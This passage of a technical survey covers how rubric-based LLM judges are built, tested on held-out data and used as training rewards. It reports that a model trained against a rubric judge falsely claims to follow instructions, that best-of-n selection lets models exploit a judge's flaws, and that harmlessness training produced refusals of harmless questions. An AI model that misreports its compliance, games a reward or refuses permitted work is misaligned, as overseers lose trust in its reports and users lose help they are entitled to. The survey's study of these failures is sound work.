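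Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, therefore keep the responses away from the writer. Their system, ReVeR, has a model reason about the prompt alone: what the user wants, which requirements are binding, what a competent reader would expect, and how an answer could fail while seeming relevant. The model then writes hard rules, which a response meets or doesn't, and principles, which a judge scores from 0 to 100. If a response meets $h$ hard rules and its average score on the principles is $\bar{p}$, its total is

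$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}.$$

The second term is always below 1, so good style cannot make up for a broken hard rule. "Is about the user's country" could stay in this rubric as a hard rule even if every response in the training data met it. The judge grades each response separately and can run a short program to check things like word counts.

Preference labels have a small role in this method, which uses them to filter training pairs. A larger model writes a rubric for each pair and grades both responses without knowing the label. The method keeps a pair only if the preferred response scored higher, and 30,310 of 41,388 pairs passed. The filter affects which rubrics the smaller model learns from but never changes the wording of a criterion. A rubric made up only of requirements that both responses meet would produce a tie and be thrown out. Ties accounted for about a fifth of the rejected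 pairs.

Liu and Wang then trained the generator further, with a reward of 1 when its rubric ranked the preferred response higher and 0 otherwise. The generator's rubrics became better at predicting preferences and less similar to experts' rubrics. This may be because, under the equation above, a criterion that both responses meet does not affect the reward. Training therefore does not favor keeping such a criterion, and the generator may replace it with one that distinguishes the two responses.

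The loss can matter when a model trains against the rubric. Liu and Wang report that training against the most accurate pairwise rubric judge in their comparison produced a model that claims to have followed the instructions but follows them less well than it did before training. Existing preference pairs probably contain few such claims, so the judge's accuracy on them wouldn't have revealed the problem.

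Rubrics written from the task alone have the opposite weakness. Deng and colleagues found them useless on RubricBench with one model, and Wang and colleagues found them poor for specialised roles. ReVeR's writer learns from a stronger model's reasoning, which should help, but neither model can produce a professional standard it hasn't learned.

### Compared with a fixed list

Dhole and Agichtein compare human-written general criteria with human-written criteria for each question. The general set has five headings, close to those Auto-Rubric learned: accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions. Judges preferred the better response most often when they used the criteria for the particular question. With more general criteria, good and bad responses often tied because both met every criterion.

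But the set-up favours specific criteria. The researchers produced the bad responses by having a model follow rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions. Such a response may be fluent and still not address the question, which is the fault that a question's own rubric detects. The judge also graded each response alone with yes-or-no verdicts. A judge that compares two responses, as in the Auto-Rubric experiments, can use "accuracy" to pick a winner even when both are fairly accurate.

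Results from training models suggest a smaller difference. Liu and colleagues used Rubric-RM to label pairs and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, as Xie and colleagues did with their fixed list. Over the raw and controlled scores on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the per-prompt rubrics averaged 48.6 and the fixed list 49.1. The judges and training prompts differed, so this is no proof that the two approaches are equal, but the extra criteria brought no visible advantage on general conversation. (Rubric-RM's model also kept its Arena-Hard score under style control, at 52.9 and 53.1, unlike the versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whose scores both papers copied. This makes it a little more likely that the copied scores came from a different way of running the benchmark.)

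The evidence favours per-prompt criteria over a general list for prompts with many explicit requirements and for specialised work. For ordinary preferences between two reasonable answers, they offer little or no improvement.

These gains come with three drawbacks, the most obvious of which is extra computation. Rubric-RM took 131 seconds to judge 100 samples, while a plain judge of similar size took 26. RRM-7B, which reasons at length before its verdict, took 203 seconds, so judges that write rubrics aren't always the slowest. Writing a rubric also takes little computation per response when many responses share a prompt, because the judge can reuse it. RubricDuo needs more calls because it revises each criterion separately.

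Per-prompt criteria are also less consistent. Two users who ask nearly the same tax question may get answers graded by different standards, and even the same prompt can produce a different rubric each time. GenRubric's training depends on this variation, since it treats eight rubrics for one prompt as eight partial views. Scores from different rubrics are hard to compare, because 15 points may be excellent under one and mediocre under another. A specific criterion can also be wrong. If the criterion that gave 144 as the largest area had given a wrong number, it would have led the weak judge to reject correct answers.

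Finally, criteria composed for each prompt are harder to review. A developer can check five headings in a few minutes and delete one that rewards numbered lists. At GenRubric's average length, the rubrics for 1,000 prompts come to about 1.25 million tokens. Deleting a bad criterion from one rubric doesn't stop the generator from writing it again for the next prompt. Preventing that takes more data and training, much as it does with a reward model. FinProBench's layers reduce the reading, because a reviewer can check a role's standard once and then read only the 13 to 17 new criteria in each task.

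## Designing a held-out test

Whether a developer uses one fixed list of criteria or writes new criteria for every prompt, they need to know how often the verdicts will be right on new prompts. Accuracy on the training pairs is the easiest evidence to get, because the learning process needs it anyway. But most datasets in this field are so small that training accuracy guarantees almost nothing about accuracy on new prompts, so the developer needs a separate test.

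### What the training pairs can guarantee

Suppose someone writes a single list before seeing any pairs, and a judge then applies it to $m$ pairs drawn at random. The judge's error on those pairs should be close to its true error, meaning its error over the population they came from. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the observed error is more than $\varepsilon$ below the true error is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$.

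A learning method compares many lists and keeps the one that does best, so it tends to pick lists that were lucky on these pairs. With $N$ possible lists, the chance that at least one looks too good by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $N$ times as large. Setting $Ne^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$ equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of the $N$ lists satisfies

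$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Suppose a method picks 5 criteria from 400 that were fixed in advance. There are about 83 billion such lists, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of that number, which is 25.1. With $\delta = 0.05$, these are the margins to add to the observed error:

| Number of pairs | Margin if the method chose the list on these pairs | Margin if the list was finished before anyone used these pairs |
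|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 324 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

If the judge is right on 70% of the training pairs, the margins in the middle column guarantee a true accuracy of at least 23% with 65 pairs, 49% with 324 and 65% with 5,000. Only the last guarantee is useful, since coin flips would get 50%. The bound covers the worst case, and real lists usually do much better. The margins in the last column are smaller because only one list is tested, so $N$ is 1.

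The bound requires the 400 criteria to be fixed in advance, a condition that is easy to break. In ICAI, a model writes the candidate criteria after reading the training pairs, so $N$ would have to count every list the model might have written. If the developer instead writes candidates from one set of pairs and selects among them on another, the bound holds for the second set.

A freely written list has far more possible versions. If a model writes about 600 tokens from 70 pairs, the number Auto-Rubric used, and each token could be any of 50,000, the margin is 6.8. Real text is more predictable. If each token adds only 2 nats to $\ln N$, as if the model chose among about seven equally likely tokens, the list adds 1,200 nats and the margin is still 2.9. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a margin this large guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 60,000 training pairs. By contrast,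 70 fresh pairs give a margin of 0.15 however long the list is.

### Tighter bounds from a language model

PAC-Bayes bounds improve on this by treating some lists as more plausible than others. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a prior, which gives every possible list $R$ a probability $P(R)$. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, take the prior from a language model, since such a model assigns a probability to any text. Their bound has the form

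$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(R) + \ln(m/\delta) + 2}{2m-1}}.$$

A list that the language model finds likely has a small $-\ln P(R)$ and so a small margin.

Akinwande and colleagues tested the PAC-Bayes bound on short text prompts for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to descriptions. With handwritten prompts on the large ImageNet dataset, the training error was 24.3% and the test error 25.6%. The PAC-Bayes bound was 31.9%, compared with 44.8% for the finite-class bound. On a smaller dataset, with only 20 images for each of ten classes, the PAC-Bayes bound rose to 63.4%, although the test error was 13.8%. A bound of 63.4% is still below the 90% error expected from guessing among ten classes, but it is above the 50% expected from guessing on preference pairs.

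Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, obtained tighter bounds from little data by showing the language model a description of the task before it assigned probabilities to prompts. Their task was to detect hate speech, with 150 to 300 examples. The description made "Is this hate speech?" a likely prompt, with a negative log probability of only 17.4 nats. The reported bound on its error was 46.8%, and its test error was 11.2%. A prompt with a long definition of hate speech had the lowest training error (8.7%), but its negative log probability of 83.3 nats raised the bound above 100%. Its test error was 14.1%, although the test was too small to show that the short prompt was better.

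The reported bounds seem slightly too good, because they match the formula printed in Madras and colleagues' paper only if we leave out a factor of 2 in its last term. With the factor included, the best bound would be about 61%.

These methods give only limited help with a rubric set. The 2 nats per token already assumed a language-model prior, so the margin for the 600-token list is still 2.9. With 70 pairs, a margin of 0.3 would leave 3.3 nats for the whole list, which is enough for fewer than two tokens. A better prior could encode generic headings such as "factual accuracy" in very few nats, but only because the language model would probably have written them without seeing any pairs. The guarantee is therefore strongest for the lists that contain the least information from the data.

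All these bounds also assume that new pairs come from the same population as the old ones. A bound computed from condolence messages doesn't cover tax questions. Akinwande and colleagues add that the model applying the prompt must not have been trained on the same data, which developers often can't check. Held-out tests have the same problem, because a judge that saw a public preference dataset during training may do well on the "unseen" half only because it memorized the labels.

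More data also can't supply information that the list leaves out. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) separates errors that shrink with more data from errors that remain because the text doesn't convey enough. In its example, a patient reports pain on a ten-point scale. A doctor who sees only the number can't distinguish between severities that get the same number, however many patients there are. Similarly, if two groups want opposite things and nothing in the prompt or the list identifies the group, one list can't satisfy both. The paper proves its results for a simplified model of prompting and doesn't test rubrics.

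### Separate pairs for separate jobs

Since the training pairs guarantee so little, the developer should divide the data before a model writes any criteria. A sound test uses four sets:

1. **Writing.** A language model reads these pairs and proposes criteria.
2. **Selection.** The developer uses these pairs to choose criteria, compare wordings and decide how long the list should be.
3. **Final test.** A judge applies the finished list to these pairs once.
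4. **Shifted test.** The judge also applies the list to pairs from another domain or another group of annotators.

A random split can put near-duplicates, such as condolence messages, in every set. The developer should therefore assign all pairs with the same prompt, or a close paraphrase of it, to one set. Assigning each topic to a single set is stricter. If all the condolence messages are in the writing set and all the tax questions are in the final test, the test shows whether the word limit drawn from condolence messages also works for tax questions.

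Accuracy after a split by prompt estimates how well the list will do on new prompts of familiar kinds. Accuracy after a split by topic is a better estimate for unfamiliar kinds, but it may be too low for a product whose users ask about the same few topics every day.

Published methods follow parts of this protocol:

| Method and data | For writing | For selection | For the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
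| ICAI, AlpacaEval | 65 pairs | The same 65 | 65 pairs |
| ICAI, larger AlpacaEval run | 324 pairs | The same 324 | 324 pairs |
| ICAI+, AlpacaEval | From 520 pairs | From the same 520 | 128 pairs |
| ICAI+, Chatbot Arena and PRISM | From 800 pairs each | From the same 800 | 400 pairs each |
| Feedback-to-Rubrics | 60% of documents | 20% | 20% |

Findeis and colleagues split AlpacaEval at random and held out the test pairs. But ICAI writes and selects principles using the same training pairs, so a principle that describes one pair too closely still gets a vote from that pair during selection.

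Clifford and colleagues also keep the test pairs out of both writing and selection, but they use the same training data for both stages. PRISM consists of conversations with several turns, so a random split of pairs could put two from the same conversation in different sets, one in training and one in test. Assigning each whole conversation to one set would prevent this.

Yoshida and colleagues come closest to the protocol. They use separate data for each of the three jobs and split it by document, so comments on the same text never appear in two sets. The drawback is that there may be few documents to split, as with the three research proposals in one of their test sets.

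A held-out test can also help show which stage of a method fails. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had a model write rubrics for legal reviews of company purchases and contracts. They developed the method on 16 tasks and held back the documents and expert rubrics of four others until the end. On those four, the full pool of candidate criteria covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. When the method picked 60 candidates without access to the expert rubric, coverage fell to 34.9%. A procedure with access to the expert rubric reached the full 87.6% with only 60 candidates, so the main problem was selection.

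Their selection rule favoured candidates with many close neighbours in the pool, which is almost the opposite of how Auto-Rubric selects for variety, so near-duplicates may have taken up many of the 60 places. The result comes from only four tasks, and the same language model wrote the candidates and checked which ones matched the experts' criteria.

After the final test, a developer working with preference pairs could run a similar check by looking for a combination of the candidates that predicts the test labels well. If there is none, the writing stage has missed something. If there is one, the selection stage may be at fault, though searching many combinations will make the candidates look better than they are.

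### Controls

A high score on new pairs doesn't show where the accuracy came from. Each of these controls tests a different explanation:

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| No rubric | The judge would have been as accurate without a list. |
| A generic handwritten list | Any sensible list would have helped as much. |
| A list learned from unrelated data | The method writes a useful list whatever pairs it receives. |
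| Flipped labels | The judge follows its own preferences and ignores the list. |

For the first three controls, the judge, the number of votes and the rest of the judging prompt should stay the same. It is especially important not to change the instruction for cases where no criterion applies, because telling the judge to choose at random can by itself lower its score. The handwritten list should be about as long as the learned one.

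Suppose a judge gets 64% of the test pairs right with no rubric, 67% with a generic handwritten list, 67.5% with a list learned from unrelated pairs, and 68% with the list under test. Three points of the four-point gain come from having any reasonable list, and another half point comes from what the method writes regardless of the data. Only the last half point would be due to the particular pairs the list was learned from, though a paper could report all four points as a gain from learning.

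The unrelated pairs should come from a different kind of judgment, such as preferences about programming style when the list is for judging condolence messages. An alternative is to keep the same pairs and shuffle their labels, so that the model reads the same prompts and responses but the labels contain no information about anyone's preferences.

Shuffling also shows how easily a method can fit noise. As Akinwande and colleagues randomly changed more of the training labels, accuracy fell on both the training and the test images. Their short prompts couldn't memorise the wrong labels. Before compression, Auto-Rubric would probably fit shuffled labels much better, because each pair has its own criteria and the model can revise them until they pass. If a method scores 90% on shuffled training labels, 95% on the real ones isn't much evidence that it has learned anything.

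For the fourth control, the developer learns the list from reversed labels and tests it on reversed labels. If the judge scores higher with the list than without it, the list can override the judge's preferences, as it did for GPT-4o in the ICAI experiments. The comparison should also include a judge whose verdicts are reversed, as Findeis and colleagues do, because an instruction to choose the worse response may explain most of the gain.

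### What to measure on each set

To calculate the generalisation gap, the developer needs the finished list's training accuracy. They should therefore run the judge with that list on all the writing and selection pairs, even if earlier versions of the criteria have already passed a check on those pairs.

The test should also measure the judge's accuracy without a rubric on every set. Suppose the judge gets 72% of the training pairs and 67% of the test pairs right with the rubric, a gap of five points. If it gets 68% and 65% right without the rubric, three of those points arise because the training pairs happened to be easier, and only the other two are evidence of overfitting.

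Coverage and precision help explain a large gap. With both measured for each criterion on every set, a developer can look for these patterns:

| Change from training to new pairs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Coverage falls almost to zero | The criterion describes details of the training prompts. |
| Coverage holds, but precision falls towards 50% | The criterion was right on the training pairs partly by luck. |
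| Precision holds on familiar topics but falls below 50% on a new one | The criterion needs a condition. |
| Both hold, but the whole list has low accuracy | Important criteria are missing, or the judge weighs them badly. |

The criterion "Is under 80 words" would show the third pattern if the shifted test contained tax questions. A developer who looked only at the overall accuracy would see a few more errors but wouldn't learn which criterion to fix.

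The figures for single criteria can be very uncertain. A criterion that applies to 5% of 400 test pairs gets 20 votes. If 14 of them are correct, its precision is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval extends about 20 points in each direction.

### How many pairs the test needs

A score of 66% on 65 test pairs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{65}} = 0.059,$$

so its 95% interval is about 11.5 points either way, from 54.5% to 77.5%. With 400 pairs, the interval would shrink to 4.6 points either way. An interval of two points either way takes about 2,150 pairs.

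Findeis and colleagues averaged results over six random splits, which is more informative than one test of 65 pairs. If we ignore the modest overlap between the test sets, the interval for the average is about five points either way. But each split produced its own list, so the average describes the learning method, not any particular list a developer might use.

Comparing two lists takes a different calculation. The developer should use both lists on the same pairs and count those on which one verdict is right and the other wrong, because only those pairs help to decide which list is better. McNemar's test uses only these pairs. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a 2020 paper on statistical power in language research, explains that the chance of detecting a difference depends on the size of the test, the size of the difference and how often the two systems agree.

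*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a convenient formula. If $q$ is the share of pairs on which exactly one of the two verdicts is right and $n$ is the number of test pairs, the smallest gain that a test will detect 80% of the time is about

$$2.802\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}.$$

The constant is the sum of 1.960, for a significance level of 5%, and 0.842, for 80% power. To detect a gain of two points when $q$ is 20%, we need

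$$n = \frac{2.802^2 \times 0.20}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}900.$$

In a test of that size, the two verdicts would differ on about 780 pairs. A two-point gain means that the better list is right on about 429 of them and the other on 351. Smaller tests can detect only much larger gains:

| Test pairs | Smallest gain detected 80% of the time when $q$ is 20% |
|---|---|
| 65 | 15.5 points |
| 128 | 11.1 points |
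| 400 | 6.3 points |
| 3,900 | 2.0 points |

The test can detect smaller gains, but it will miss them more often. A non-significant result on 400 pairs is therefore weak evidence that a list adds nothing. In the example with four controls, confirming the last half point would take about 63,000 pairs.

Testing every list on the same pairs requires less data. With different pairs for each list and accuracies near 66%, detecting a two-point difference would take about 8,800 pairs per list. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar reduction for 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, where the unpaired calculation needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

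The pairing can also reduce the number of human labels needed. When every verdict names a winner, exactly one of two different verdicts matches the label. The developer can therefore run both lists on 3,900 unlabelled pairs and ask people to label only the 780 or so on which the verdicts differ. This gives the difference in accuracy between the two lists, but not the accuracy of either one. Further controls would also require labels for the pairs on which their verdicts differ.

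Several things raise the number of pairs the test needs. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a true gain of two points is measured as 1.6, and the test needs about 6,100 pairs. Pairs that share a prompt provide less information than independent ones, and the judge's randomness adds noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that accounts for repeated runs, so a developer can calculate whether extra votes from the judge are worth the cost. Extra votes can't make up for too few pairs, because they don't show how the list performs on other prompts.

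Repeating a test with several models is not a substitute for testing on more datasets. Clifford and colleagues calculate their margins of error from 18 combinations of dataset and model as if these were independent results. But there are only three datasets, and all six models were tested on the same pairs in each. An unusually easy test set would raise all six scores, so the uncertainty about new data is probably larger than the published margins.

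### Using the same test pairs again

Each time a developer changes the list of criteria in response to a test result and runs the test again, the score becomes less trustworthy, even if no test pair ever goes into the prompt that writes the criteria. The developer keeps changes that raised the score and drops those that didn't, and some of the kept changes will suit these particular pairs by chance.

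Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions can easily inflate the reported accuracy by more than the gain the developer wants to detect. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a list on the same 400 pairs. All have the same true accuracy, and any two give different verdicts on 20% of the pairs. On average, the highest-scoring version will score about three points above its true accuracy. If the developer reports only that version, the score will look like a real improvement.

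Choosing the best of 20 lists written in advance is manageable because the finite-class bound already accounts for the number of lists. That bound no longer applies when each new list depends on earlier test results. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) compares the two cases. To keep every estimate within five points of the truth with 95% confidence, one list needs about 740 test pairs, and 20 lists written in advance need about 1,340. If each list depends on earlier results, the safe option is to use fresh pairs for every list, which takes about 26,700 in total.

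*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a safer way to reuse test data. A program keeps the test set hidden and returns the training score for each request unless the test score is clearly different, in which case it returns the test score with random noise added. The developer learns about serious overfitting but gets little information to exploit. This protection also runs out, because the number of bad ideas such a system can handle grows only with the square of the number of test items, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018).

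For most developers, it's simpler to do all the repeated work on the selection set and not use the final test until the list, the judge and the judging prompt are fixed. Using the test for smaller choices also counts as repeated use. For example, Clifford and colleagues chose lists of 30 principles after comparing the accuracy of lists of different lengths. If that comparison used the test pairs, the final scores may be slightly too high. Public benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale, because many teams adjust their methods after seeing the scores.

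### When the rubric will train a model

A list that passes all these tests may still be a poor guide for training. Held-out pairs measure whether the judge can choose between existing responses, but training produces new responses and favours whichever ones the judge scores highly.

A judge can be accurate on random pairs and still choose badly when it picks the best of many responses. Suppose 2% of a model's responses have a flaw that the rubric rewards heavily. When only one response in a pair has the flaw, the judge always prefers it and people always prefer the other. In all other pairs, the judge agrees with people. In randomly chosen pairs, exactly one response has the flaw 3.9% of the time, so the judge's accuracy is about 96%. But if the judge picks the best of 100 responses, there is an 87% chance that at least one has the flaw and therefore wins. Training that rewards the winners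 will make the flaw common.

Most of the evidence on whether a judge's accuracy predicts the quality of the model trained with it concerns reward models, which play the same part in training as a judge with a rubric. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a synthetic setting to compare the accuracy of reward models with the quality of the models trained with them. The correlation was positive but weak, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce models of quite different quality. The strength of the relationship also depended heavily on how they measured accuracy.

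A reward model with lower held-out accuracy can still produce a better model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares training on AI labels with training on human ones, a reward model that agreed with held-out human choices on 74.2% of pairs produced a better model after reinforcement learning than one that agreed on 77.9%. This is one comparison, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

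*RewardBench 2* (2025) trained models with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, using reward models of different quality. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced about equally good models. Results were significantly worse when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO training, or had started from a different base model than the one being trained. A held-out test may therefore be good at rejecting bad rubric sets but not at ranking decent ones, and its prompts should resemble those used in training. We don't know whether the finding about base models applies to rubrics, whose judge is usually a different model from the one being trained.

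Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores of the model's own responses are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measures accuracy separately on responses from the model about to be trained and on responses from an existing dataset, as well as how much the reward varies across the model's own responses. If a reward model gives nearly all of those responses the same score, the model being trained learns slowly, even when the ranking is accurate. A rubric set can have the same problem. If every response a model writes is already "clear" and "well organised", those criteria can't help it improve. The developer can check for this by measuring coverage on pairs of the model's own responses.

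Training can also make a model exploit a judge's mistake that a second judge would catch. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), models trained with a strong emphasis on harmlessness refused to answer questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while one kept out of training penalised them. On another dataset, where the prompts were harmful, refusing was correct and this conflict didn't arise. A test with only harmful prompts would have hidden the problem.

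The direct test is to train a model with the rubric and ask people whether they prefer its responses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) did this for reward models by having visitors to Chatbot Arena compare the trained models. The paper describes this as too expensive to repeat for every reward model and uses the results to find cheaper measures that predict them. A developer with a rubric set could start with a short training run and save the model at several points. People, or at least a judge from another model family, would then compare responses from the saved versions with those from the model before training, without seeing the rubric. The comparison should include prompts from the shifted test, where a rubric set that suits the training prompts is most likely to reward the wrong thing.
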